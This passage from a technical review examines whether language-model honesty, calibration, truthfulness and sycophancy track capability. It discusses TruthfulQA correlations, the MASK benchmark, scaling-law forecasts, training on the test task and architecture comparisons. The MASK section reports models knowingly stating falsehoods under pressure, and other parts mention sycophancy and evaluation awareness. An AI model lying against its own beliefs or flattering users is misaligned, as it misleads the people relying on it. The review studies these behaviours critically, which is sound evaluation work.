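However, a correlation of 0.81 does not prove that the test works this way. The correlation could be just as high if greater capability really made models more honest, or if the developers of the most capable models also trained hardest for honesty. In an online discussion of the study, one of its researchers agreed that the correlations do not establish an intrinsic or causal connection and said that they depend on the chosen models and capability benchmarks. The researcher added that the team does not claim the correlations will persist in more capable models or after new safety training.

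The researcher also thought the method makes most sense for models with the same kind of training, or even from the same family. This is a substantial concession, because the published figures pool models from many families. The paper makes stronger claims in places, such as that TruthfulQA performance is "highly determined by general upstream capabilities".

The result for TruthfulQA also depends on the scoring. When the models wrote their own answers and GPT-4o judged them, truthfulness correlated with capability at only 0.33 among chat models, which is low by the team's standard. A model can avoid falsehood by replying that it has no comment, which requires no knowledge. When the score also required answers to be informative, the correlation rose to 0.73. Among base models, the correlation was higher for truthfulness alone (0.75) than for the combined score (0.50).

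### Two measures of calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Ren and colleagues compared two common measures of this. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a model gives and what turns out to be true. For answers that are either right or wrong, let c be the model's confidence and a(c) the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Then

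Brier score = E[(a(c) − c)²] + E[a(c)(1 − a(c))]

where E is the average over answers. The first term measures poor calibration. Its square root is the other measure, the root-mean-square calibration error. The second term approaches zero as a model becomes more accurate, however well or badly it is calibrated.

A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 (lower is better). A model that is right 95% of the time but always reports 80% confidence is worse calibrated, yet its Brier score is much better, at 0.15² + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.07.

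The same thing happens with real models. Across the chat models, the Brier score, scaled so that higher means better calibrated, had a correlation of 0.955 with MMLU accuracy (used here instead of the general capability score). For calibration error alone, the correlation was 0.20. A researcher who used the Brier score would conclude that calibration tracks capability almost perfectly, while one who used calibration error would see at most a weak relation. The second result is imprecise, however, because with 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.55.

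### Honesty separated from accuracy

A model's wrong answer may be a mistake or a lie. The MASK benchmark distinguishes the two by comparing the model's answer under pressure to lie with its answer when that pressure is absent. Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples contains a factual proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and a human-written prompt designed to elicit a false statement.

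The researchers first ask the model about the fact in neutral terms, three times. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief, B. For yes-or-no propositions, two indirect questions provide a further check. The pressure prompt then yields a statement, S, and another language model converts both S and B into a definite position on the proposition. With T for the true answer, the definitions are

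accurate: B = T

lie: S ≠ B

A model that believes a falsehood and repeats it is inaccurate but honest. If the model evades the question or has no consistent belief, the example does not count as a lie. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies. The automated procedure agreed with the team's own labels 86.4% of the time on 150 hand-labelled examples.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 widely used models and compared 27 of them by training compute. As compute increased, accuracy rose (rank correlation 0.873) and the honesty score fell (rank correlation −0.599). They conclude that scale improves accuracy without making models more honest.

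Results within one model family help to check this. The table shows percentages for the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models. The last column is calculated from the two before it and leaves out evasions and missing beliefs.

| Parameters | Accurate | Honest statements | Lies | Lies as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.8 | 15.9 | 15.4 | 49 |
| 1.5 billion | 28.8 | 25.7 | 26.9 | 51 |
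| 3 billion | 46.8 | 30.7 | 33.8 | 52 |
| 7 billion | 51.6 | 28.9 | 39.0 | 57 |
| 14 billion | 64.4 | 26.5 | 47.7 | 64 |
| 32 billion | 63.7 | 28.7 | 43.9 | 60 |
| 72 billion | 66.0 | 23.2 | 49.2 | 68 |

The smallest model has the best honesty score in the family, at about 85%, even though it made a clearly honest statement in only 16% of the examples. In most of the others, it evaded the question or had no consistent belief to contradict. Holding a stable belief is partly an ability, so the honesty score still partly reflects capability, but lower capability raises the score.

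This exaggerates the trend but does not account for all of it. The share of lies triples from the smallest model to the largest, while the last column rises only from 49% to 68%. Ren and colleagues made a similar correction across their sample by excluding examples where the model held no belief. This weakened the negative correlation with compute, which disappeared under a stricter measure that counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts.

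Not all other model families follow the Qwen 2.5 pattern. The Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters lied in 23.5%, 43.5% and 28.0% of cases, although the two larger ones were about equally accurate. Between developers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most accurate model (82.2%) and lied in 26.6% of cases, while xAI's Grok 2 was 72.5% accurate and lied in 63.0%. A short instruction to be honest and truthful raised Llama 2 7B's honesty score by 12.2 percentage points with no change to the model.

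MASK provides good evidence that scale does not reliably make models more honest, but much weaker evidence that scale makes them lie more, because the training recipe appears to matter at least as much. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so newer post-training may have changed the pattern.

### A claimed alignment transition

In *Lying Is Just a Phase* (May 2026), Adil Amin proposed that the reversal in TruthfulQA reflects a general transition, in which truthfulness falls as reasoning improves in small models but rises with it in larger ones. His main evidence for the pattern in small models is the correlation of −0.989 between TruthfulQA and the commonsense reasoning test HellaSwag across the eight Pythia models. *The Hidden Alignment Transition in Language Model Scaling* (Amin, 2026), an interactive companion to the paper, puts the transition at about 3.5 billion parameters.

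The paper is a preprint. Its companion page lists it under NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, while another copy of the page, Amin's *CAPE* (2026), labels the paper "Nature". These are the author's own labels and not evidence that either venue accepted it.

A correlation near −1 across eight sizes of one model family is much less informative than it looks. As the invented models below grow in equal steps, their reasoning scores rise and the share of their replies containing a semicolon happens to fall.

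| Invented model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative width | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Reasoning score | 30 | 34 | 39 | 44 | 50 | 55 | 59 | 62 |
| Replies with a semicolon (%) | 24 | 23 | 22 | 21 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 15 |

In the invented data, reasoning scores and semicolon use correlate at −0.991, although there is no reason to think that one suppresses the other. Any two quantities that change steadily with model size will correlate near 1 or −1. Comparing the changes from each model to the next is more informative because it removes the steady trend. The correlation between these changes is 0.05.

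Amin reports a permutation test with a p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁵. Such a test shuffles one set of scores among the models and counts how often the shuffled data give a correlation at least as strong as the real one. Eight models allow 8! = 40,320 orders, so this p-value is close to the lowest possible. The two sets of scores are therefore very unlikely to line up by accident, but both could still follow model size, or something else that changes with size. The semicolon data would pass the same test, with a two-sided p-value of 2/40,320, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

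Pythia also provides little evidence of a transition. Two of its eight models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, are above the 3.5-billion threshold, but the correlation across all eight is −0.989, so the points lie almost on one falling line. The 95% interval for the threshold runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion, so the reversal could come later, but Pythia would then have few or no models above it. When Amin combines several families, the correlation below the threshold is only −0.53. It stays negative when he leaves out any one family, so its direction is more robust than its strength.

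Amin attributes the negative correlation to a small model's output layer being too narrow to express reasoning and truthfulness together. To support this, Amin divides both benchmark scores by the model's width, the length of its list of activations, and finds that the negative correlation vanishes. But this division would remove almost any negative correlation of this kind, because width grows with model size and both divided scores therefore fall as models get larger. In the invented data, dividing by width changes the correlation from −0.991 to +0.999.

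An experiment on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model provides better evidence. Giving it a wider output layer raised the similarity between its internal signals for reasoning and truthfulness from 0.64 to 0.81. The experiment avoids the problem of comparing models of different sizes, but it tested only one model and measured activations rather than whether the model's answers were true.

The claimed positive correlation between truthfulness and capability above 3.5 billion parameters has some independent support. Most of the base models in *Safetywashing* are larger than that, and their TruthfulQA scores rise with capability. This could happen without a transition at that size, because TruthfulQA and capability benchmarks both test factual knowledge, so a model that knows more facts will do better on both.

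Amin reports that training data and recipe shift the threshold. At about the same small size, the gain in TruthfulQA per point of HellaSwag was 0.025 in Qwen 2.5 and 0.830 in Qwen 3. He attributes the difference to better selection of the training text, though the two generations may differ in other ways. He also says his claim would be weaker if the relation between the two scores never changed sign in a family of five or more models between 0.1 and 10 billion parameters. But Qwen 3 shows a positive relation at every size he tested, and he counts it as a confirmation because he says curated data removed the conflict. Unless he specifies in advance which training data have this effect, families with and without a reversal can both be made to fit the theory.

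## Forecasts from public benchmark scores and training on the test task

The evidence so far gives many reasons to doubt that capability causes the behaviours that rise or fall with it. But researchers can make forecasts without knowing the cause, as long as the relation they rely on still holds for the next model. Some relations that researchers fitted between benchmark scores have held well for later models, while others shifted when developers changed their training.

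### Why a forecast can do without a cause

The equation from the invented example, M = a + bC + gP + e, helps to explain when this works. Suppose developers have habits, so that the intensity of post-training P usually follows capability C:

P = p₀ + p₁C + u

Here u is how far a particular developer departs from the habit. Putting this into the equation for M gives

M = (a + gp₀) + (b + gp₁)·C + gu + e

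A line fitted to M and C alone estimates the two brackets, so its forecast for a new model is off by about gu + e. The forecast is good if developers keep to the habit (u is small) or if post-training hardly affects the marker (g is small). Its accuracy does not depend on how much of the slope comes from b.

In the invented data, the habit implies post-training at level 2.6 for a model with capability 100. The fourth developer used level 3, so the forecast missed by 24 × 0.4 = 9.6 points. A forecaster who knew that the true effect of capability is −0.2, and applied it to Cedar's best model, would have predicted 54 and missed the actual score of 78 by 24 points. Knowing the causal effect made the forecast worse because the forecaster ignored how developers usually change post-training as their models improve.

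Some successful forecasting methods contain no causal theory. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to predict a model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and its errors on individual tokens. Its mean error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic scaling curves. With scale, accuracy improved steadily on some tasks, levelled off on others and fell on others, and no single formula fitted them all.

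### From benchmark scores to held-out models

Ruan and colleagues use a simpler relation in their observational scaling laws. They start from the table behind their general capability score. The table covers 21 model families and eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. The first three principal components account for about 97% of the variation. The first is the general score, the second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third mostly reflects programming. Each model m therefore gets three capability scores, S_m.

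The next step is to fit one curve for all families between these scores and the error rate E on some other task:

E_m ≈ h · σ(β·S_m + α)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, β gives a weight to each capability score, and h adjusts the curve's height. The family does not appear in this equation. It appears only in the conversion from training compute K to capability, which has its own slope and intercept for each family f:

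S_m ≈ θ_f · log(K_m) + ν_f

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the performance of the other 30. They focused on abilities that other researchers had called emergent, meaning that models score at chance level up to some scale and then improve sharply. These included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. With enough models, the apparent jump became a steep but smooth curve, and results from weak models were enough to predict where it would rise. In seven of eight test set-ups with varying cut-offs between weak and strong models, predictions from the three capability scores had much lower overall error than predictions from compute or model size.

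Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The curves predicted results on the emergent tasks accurately. Their predictions for mathematics problems answered without step-by-step reasoning were somewhat off but followed the general trend. This is good evidence, because nobody could have adjusted the curves to fit the new models. The evidence for the prediction of GPT-4's results as an agent is weaker, because that test held out only the top tenth of models, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other.

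These forecasts are also less forward-looking than they seem, because the method predicts one of a model's scores from its other scores, so someone has to train and test the model first. To forecast a model that does not exist yet, a researcher must start from compute and know how compute converts to scores in that model's family, which nobody knows for a new developer.

### What the family terms absorb

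The conversions differ greatly. The table gives the ones Ruan and colleagues fitted for the first capability score in five families. The last column shows the expected score, calculated from these fits, of a model trained with 10²³ operations.

| Family | Gain from tenfold compute | R² | Score at 10²³ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.34 |
| Falcon | 0.29 | 0.94 | 0.14 |
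| Llama 2 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| BLOOM | 0.17 | 0.98 | −0.13 |
| StarCoder | 0.19 | 0.97 | −0.22 |

Within each family, compute predicts capability very closely, although Llama 2's perfect fit means little because it is based on only three models. But at the same compute, the families differ widely in capability. A Llama 2 model would need about 2.6 times as much compute to match a Qwen 1.5 model trained with 10²³ operations.

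Ruan and colleagues describe this as a difference in how efficiently families turn compute into capability. The family terms absorb anything that distinguishes one developer's models from another's, including architecture, the quality of the training text and how closely the training resembles the benchmarks. StarCoder, for example, is a family trained on code, so its low general score partly reflects its developers' goals. Using these terms also assumes that the recipe stays the same within a family, which Ruan and colleagues acknowledge may be untrue. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* builds differences between families into the scaling law because leaving them out may make predictions less accurate, but estimating these differences more accurately doesn't show what causes them.

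### Training on the test task

Much of the explanation may be that some developers prepare their models for the kind of test that researchers use. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. A developer may add instructions and answers to the pretraining text, rewrite documents as questions, or choose the pretraining mix by its effect on benchmark scores, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3. This isn't cheating, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard it as acceptable or at least unavoidable, but it makes comparisons misleading when some developers do more of it than others.

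They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems that take several steps. Technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023, so they divided the models at November 2023 and fitted

A = α · max(0, log K − k₀) + θN + r + e

A is accuracy, K is pretraining compute and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log K reaches k₀, then rises linearly with log K, with slope α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. This advantage was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. A forecaster who had fitted the line to older models alone would have underestimated the accuracy of newer ones by about that much.

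The proposed correction is to give every model the same preparation before the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues finetuned all 56 models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing them on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics examples before testing them on GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and some rose tens of points from chance level. The gap between the two groups shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant.

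The finetuning might have erased real differences between models, but this is unlikely to explain the result. Compute predicted MMLU scores better after finetuning than before, with R² rising from 0.943 to 0.989, so the more heavily trained models still scored higher. The learning rate might also have favoured older models. When the team gave the newer models the rate that suited them best, the older models' half-point lead on MMLU became a half-point lead for the newer ones.

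An experiment using only older models supports this explanation. The team finetuned copies of these models on the task data, and the copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than newer models had beaten older ones. The difference disappeared when the team gave both groups the same further finetuning. Task preparation can therefore produce a gap as large as the observed one without any change in architecture, model size or pretraining.

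Newer models may still have had other advantages. In a mediation analysis, the team estimated that the part of the improvement not due to task preparation was −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K. The standard errors are 0.9 and 3.2 points, so the 95% intervals run from about −2.2 to 1.4 and from −6.3 to 6.3. A gain of several points in mathematics from other sources is therefore still possible. The analysis also assumes that finetuning a finished base model has much the same effect as mixing task data into its pretraining, and that there was enough finetuning to prepare every model equally.

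### Familiar formats and leaked answers

Training on the test task differs from contamination, which may let a model memorise the answers. For example, training on other multiple-choice questions teaches a model to choose from lettered options without exposing it to any of the test.

To tell these apart, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of the questions. HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school-level questions, normally use a continuation format, in which the model never sees a list of options. The researcher checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. MMLU normally lists the options with letters. The table gives the size of the gap between newer and older models in percentage points, regardless of which group scored higher.

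| Benchmark | Continuation format | Lettered options | Lettered options after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Only the gaps in the middle column are statistically significant, and the newer models were ahead in all three. If newer models had memorised the answers, they should also have been ahead in the continuation format, which uses the same questions. Leaked MMLU questions could have included the letters, which would help only with lettered options, but this would not explain the gaps on ARC and HellaSwag, which the team itself had converted to that format. Familiarity with the format is therefore the better explanation, and it means that the newer models probably did not know more than older ones trained with the same compute.

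A forecaster can look for contamination by comparing a new test with an older one. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this with a 2025 mathematics competition. They predicted each model's score on it from an older mathematics benchmark, then checked whether models released after the competition did better than predicted. Across 90 models, the later ones had a small advantage, but it could easily have been chance (p = 0.15). This method can detect a sudden benefit from having seen one set of questions, but it would miss practice on competition problems in general, because that raises both scores.

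The lettered format could also matter in the preference study by Mazeika and colleagues, which tested models from before and after the change in late 2023. If practice with lettered questions alone added 11 or 12 points on ARC and HellaSwag, it may also explain some of the increase in consistent preferences. Finetuning all the models on the same unrelated multiple-choice questions and then repeating the preference test would show how much of the increase comes from practice.

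### Family rankings and apparent emergence

The correction also changed which models looked best. Before it, Qwen 1.5 outperformed Llama 2 and Pythia at every level of compute, and every Pythia model was at chance level, so making Pythia larger seemed pointless. Qwen 1.5's pretraining mix included instruction data, while Pythia's text probably contained very little that resembled the tests. Once all three families had the same preparation, they followed nearly the same trend with compute. Much of Qwen's apparent efficiency in Ruan and colleagues' conversions may therefore come from familiarity with the tests.

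The correction moved models by an average of 7.7 places in the ranking of 56 on GSM8K, and one moved by 21. On MMLU, the average was 4.8 places and the largest move was 16. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also measured how much the best accuracy at each level of compute had improved since November 2023. The correction reduced this improvement to between a fifth and a sixth of its apparent size.

Apparent emergence also depended on preparation for the test task. The team finetuned the older models step by step and recorded the compute at which MMLU scores began to rise above chance. It also fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of compute.

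| Multiple-choice examples seen | Compute at which scores leave chance level | R² of the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.632 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.804 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.913 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.950 |

With 64,000 examples, the threshold fell to about 1/23 of its original value, roughly from the scale of Pythia 6.9B to that of Pythia 410M. On MMLU, the sharp rise remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Brier score, which is a smoother measure than accuracy. This result conflicts with an earlier argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that emergence comes from all-or-nothing measures such as accuracy and would disappear with a smoother one.

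Ruan and colleagues showed that the rise of emergent abilities can be predicted from other benchmark scores, but the finetuning results show that the compute at which an ability emerges is not fixed. A developer who adds the right data can make it emerge with less than a tenth of the compute, and a forecast based on compute would miss this.

### Size hidden in the capability score

A capability score extracted from benchmarks can also be a poor measure of capability, because it may reflect model size instead. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a measurement reflects what it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a University of Oxford master's thesis made public in February 2026, traces the problem to the factor models used to extract the score. Psychologists developed them for people, who have nothing like a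 parameter count, so the factor models have no separate variable for size.

A simple case illustrates the problem. Suppose every benchmark score is the sum of the logarithm of model size and an ability specific to that benchmark, which has half the variance of size and is unrelated to anything else. One benchmark then correlates with size at

1 / √1.5 ≈ 0.82

In the average of eight benchmarks, the specific abilities mostly cancel out, and the correlation with size rises to

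1 / √(1 + 0.5/8) ≈ 0.97

Adding benchmarks makes the score look more reliable because it tracks model size more closely. A researcher who then uses the score to report that a behaviour rises with "capability" has mostly found that it rises with size.

The thesis proposes a statistical model in which an AI model's size influences several capabilities, which in turn produce its benchmark scores with some measurement error. The statistical model was fitted to public leaderboard results and predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately than observational scaling laws did. Separating scale from capability can therefore improve forecasts as well as explanations.

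The claim that the main factor stands for size is too strong for some samples, though. In Ruan and colleagues' data, Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, answered 58% of MMLU questions correctly, while BLOOM, with 176 billion, answered 31%. Ruan and colleagues single out the Phi models as exceptions and point to their synthetic training data. The more training data differs between developers, the less a common factor can measure size alone.

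It may then measure preparation for tests instead. In the first capability score of Ruan and colleagues, GSM8K and MMLU have the largest weights, 0.55 and 0.45, and newer models had a clear advantage on both. If a model gained 19.1 points on GSM8K and 7.3 on MMLU from task preparation and nothing else changed, its capability score would rise by

0.55 × 0.191 + 0.45 × 0.073 ≈ 0.14

For a Llama 2 model, that is the same gain as from about 1.8 times as much compute.

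### Attainable scores in later models

Few studies have tested whether a relation with compute survives from one period to the next. Zhang and colleagues did so with thousands of models from a public leaderboard. Most of these are post-trained versions of a much smaller number of base models, so many have the same pretraining compute but very different scores. Instead of the average, the team estimated the score that 98% of models with a given compute do not exceed. They call this the capability boundary, and describe it with an S-shaped curve in z, the base-10 logarithm of compute:

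q(z) = y₀ + L · σ(a + βz)

The curve starts at y₀ and can rise by at most L. To place it at the 98th percentile, the fitting procedure penalises the curve for falling below a model's score about 49 times as heavily as for exceeding it by the same amount.

Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods spanning mid-2022 to March 2025. They fitted the curve to each of the first three periods and tested each fit on the period that followed. The table gives the attainable score for a base model trained with 10²⁴ operations, estimated from a single fit to all four periods.

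| Benchmark | Subject | Attainable score | Did the curve hold for later models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 0.70 | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 0.56 | Yes |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 0.54 | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.42 | Yes |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 0.83 | Some drift |
| MATH Level 5 | Difficult mathematics | 0.54 | No, more later models exceeded it |

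For the four stable benchmarks, the share of later models at or below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Even if twice as many new models as expected exceeded the curve, 4% instead of 2%, the error would be only two points. A curve that is far too high would also come within two points, because the share cannot be more than 100%. The team's other measure, the penalty used for fitting, does count such errors, and it was also stable for these four benchmarks.

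Compute also improves the forecasts less than one might expect. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the coverage error was 2.2 points for the S-shaped curve and 3.6 for a constant that ignored compute. Three of the four periods last only three months, and Zhang and colleagues compared models only where the compute ranges of the two periods overlapped. The results therefore support forecasts for the next few months at compute levels already observed, but provide little evidence about much larger models.

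In a longer check, the team tested about 2,400 further models released between April 2024 and March 2026, including new families such as Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The results give some reassurance, because the older curves mostly remained above the best new scores. The main exception was again MATH Level 5, where the improvement was concentrated in models with high compute.

The benchmarks that drifted are the ones where post-training makes the most difference. Base models score close to the attainable limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. If post-training contributes most of a score, a better post-training method can raise the limit without more pretraining compute. Training on the test task may be another reason for the drift, because by mid-2024 many developers probably already trained for multiple-choice questions, while methods for training on mathematics were still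 improving quickly.

A separate fit by model size shows larger changes over time. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated limit on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, even though the curve for compute was stable. Both findings can hold if developers trained later models of the same size on more text, which raises compute but not the parameter count. For example, Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B were trained with similar amounts of compute, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that they perform about equally well. A forecast based on size would have put the smaller model far behind.

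### Which changes in training break a forecast

A trend can give good forecasts even if its cause is unknown, when the next model is in the same range of compute as the earlier ones and has the same kind of training. Forecasts are also better when the outcome is similar to the scores used to predict it, because a change in training is then likely to affect both in the same way. This is probably why Ruan and colleagues could predict one ability from others even for new model families, while predictions from compute alone were worse.

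Forecasts are most likely to fail after changes that raise either the predictor or the predicted outcome but not both. Adding task-like text to the training data raises benchmark scores at the same compute. Training small models on synthetic data, or on far more text than before, breaks trends with model size, and new reinforcement learning methods can break trends with pretraining compute. If a forecast starts from a capability score, practice with the test format can raise that score without affecting the behaviour the forecaster wants to predict.

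Behavioural markers are more vulnerable to these changes than abilities. Nearly every developer wants higher scores in mathematics and programming, so competition keeps their habits similar and u stays small. Developers do not agree in this way on how readily a model should defer to a user or how persuasive it should be. OpenAI's two early finetuned models differed widely in sycophancy even though the company used the same general method for both.

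The idea of an attainable limit also carries over poorly to sycophancy. Developers try to get as close as they can to the limit in mathematics, so that limit helps predict how the models they release will perform. A limit on sycophancy would describe the most sycophantic model that someone could make with a given amount of compute, which is of little use for predicting the next assistant. A forecaster needs to know how sycophantic a typical model will be, and that depends on what its developer decides to reward.

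## Architecture compared with data and size held fixed

A forecast can also fail because the next model has a different architecture. Like post-training, architecture can be a confounder. Comparisons of existing models, such as T5 and OLMo in the cross-tuning study, rarely separate the effect of architecture from that of training data.

A transformer uses attention to draw on earlier tokens, while a recurrent model keeps a fixed-size summary of them and updates it after every token. A state-space model works much like a recurrent model but updates its summary differently. A mixture-of-experts model is usually a transformer in which part of each layer has many alternative versions, called experts. A small component called a router sends each token through only a few of them.

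Such differences could change a behavioural marker. A model with a fixed-size summary might not retain an opinion that the user stated many pages earlier. It would then look less sycophantic only because it had lost that information.

### Three architectures trained on the same text

To isolate architecture, researchers can build a matched model suite, a set of models in which one factor varies while the others stay fixed.

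Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained 18 such models: six transformers, six Mamba state-space models and six RWKV recurrent models. They used the same six random seeds for each architecture. They trained all three architectures on the same sequences at the same steps, with the same tokenization. They also analysed existing transformers covering a much wider range of sizes.

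| Models | Architecture | Training text | Parameters | Seeds per size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Transformer | The Pile | 14 million to 12 billion | 10 up to 410 million, then 1 |
| Open-GPT2 | Transformer | OpenWebText | 117 and 345 million | 4 |
| Parc-Pythia | Transformer | OpenWebText | 160 million | 6 |
| Parc-Mamba | State-space | OpenWebText | 130 million | 6 |
| Parc-RWKV | Recurrent | OpenWebText | 169 million | 6 |

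They analysed 1,418 pretraining checkpoints in total and recorded the probability that each gave to about 78,000 words in sentences from the web. They excluded sentences that appeared in the training data.

They then tried to predict these probabilities from simple properties of the words. One is frequency, or how common the word is overall. Another is n-gram probability, which is how often the word follows the preceding n − 1 words in a large body of text. After "salt and", for example, "the" has the higher frequency, but "pepper" has the higher 3-gram probability. The last property is the similarity in meaning between the word and its context. For each checkpoint, the team fitted

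log P(word) = b₀ + b₁ · log(frequency) + b₂ · log(5-gram probability) + b₃ · similarity + e

with every variable rescaled so that the coefficients are comparable.

The coefficients changed in the same order in every model. Early in training, b₁ rose sharply from about zero, b₃ rose with it, and b₂ dipped slightly below zero. Next, b₁ fell while b₂ rose sharply. Finally, the coefficients began to settle. In a separate analysis of n-grams one to five words long, the models' predictions matched the frequencies of single words most closely at first, then those of two-word sequences, and so on up to five words.

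The three properties explained between 86% and 98% of the variance when the influence of frequency peaked, but at that point the models were barely trained and did little more than reproduce word frequencies. The share then fell, though it stayed above 50% even in the largest models. It fell most in the largest Pythia models, which matter most to forecasters, as they began to outperform smaller ones on benchmarks.

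### How close this comes to a developmental law

Michaelov and colleagues provide better evidence for a developmental law than a trend across released models would. They specify the marker, the order of the changes and the range of models. They also follow each model through its own training, so differences between developers cannot produce the sequence of changes. The matched models show that the sequence does not depend on attention. Random seeds made almost no difference, whereas in the cross-tuning study they accounted for more than half of the variation in cognitive biases.

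The phases came in a consistent order, but their timing varied. Larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier than smaller ones, but the pattern was reversed in the two sizes of Open-GPT2. Similarly, *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) reports that other neural networks follow the same set of scaling laws across architectures and datasets, but with exponents that depend on details such as the training algorithm.

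The evidence on architecture is also limited to small, briefly trained models. The Mamba and RWKV models have at most 169 million parameters and were trained on about 2 billion tokens, compared with 5.9 trillion for Olmo 3. They could behave differently from transformers later in training or at larger sizes.

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the prediction task itself may be the main cause of the phases. This is plausible because any model that learns to predict text can reduce its errors quickly by learning which words are common, then improve by learning which words follow which. How a model responds when a user disagrees with it depends on which conversations appear in the training data and which responses post-training rewards, rather than on the prediction task. This may be why Huang and Cai saw sycophancy appear at different stages in Olmo 3 and Apertus.

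Even models that make very similar predictions overall can behave differently. From step 80 onwards, the word log-probabilities of the matched models correlated at 0.93 or more, including across architectures. If two models' log-probabilities have the same standard deviation σ, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

σ · √(2 · (1 − 0.93)) ≈ 0.37σ

If σ is 3, for example, this is about 1.1, so the two models' probabilities for a word typically differ by a factor of about three. That is enough to reverse a mild preference between agreeing and disagreeing with a user. The result therefore does not extend to sycophancy or values, or to evaluation awareness, whose trend with size differed between model families.

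### Architectures that improve at different rates

Architectures that learn in the same order may still differ in how much they gain from scale. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) pretrained ten architectures on the same English web text for the same number of steps, then finetuned them on the same language tasks. The table gives scores for four of them on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The Evolved Transformer is a design found by automated search, the Switch Transformer is a mixture of experts, and the Performer uses a form of attention that needs less computation.

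| Architecture | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 56.9 | 65.3 | 74.0 | 78.3 | 81.5 |
| Evolved Transformer | 57.1 | 66.2 | 70.5 | 77.1 | 78.3 |
| Switch Transformer | 63.8 | 68.0 | 74.1 | 75.8 | 75.2 |
| Performer | 48.8 | 51.1 | 53.4 | 52.4 | – |

Tay and colleagues conclude that the best architecture can change with scale. Some of the reversals in ranking are weak evidence for this. The Evolved Transformer leads the standard one by only 0.2 and 0.9 points at the two smallest sizes, and gaps that small could be due to chance. Another close variant of the transformer scored 74.5, 74.3 and 82.9 at the three largest sizes, which suggests that single results can be off by several points. The Switch Transformer's early lead is larger, but its "tiny" version has 174 million parameters to the standard transformer's 16 million and uses nearly three times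 as much computation. Tay and colleagues also warn that they scaled up the largest Switch model poorly.

The architectures differ much more clearly in their rates of improvement. From tiny to large, the standard transformer gained 21.4 points and the Performer only 3.6. A regression across architectures therefore needs a separate slope for each one, not just a separate intercept. A forecaster who uses a trend fitted only to transformers could be badly wrong about a model with a new design.

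Even the ranking of these slopes depends on the definition of size. Tay and colleagues fitted pretraining performance against computation and got a slope of 0.54 for the standard transformer and 0.50 for the Universal Transformer, which reuses the same parameters in several layers. The slopes against the number of parameters were 0.47 and 0.56, so the Universal Transformer appeared to scale better by that measure.

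### Total and active parameters

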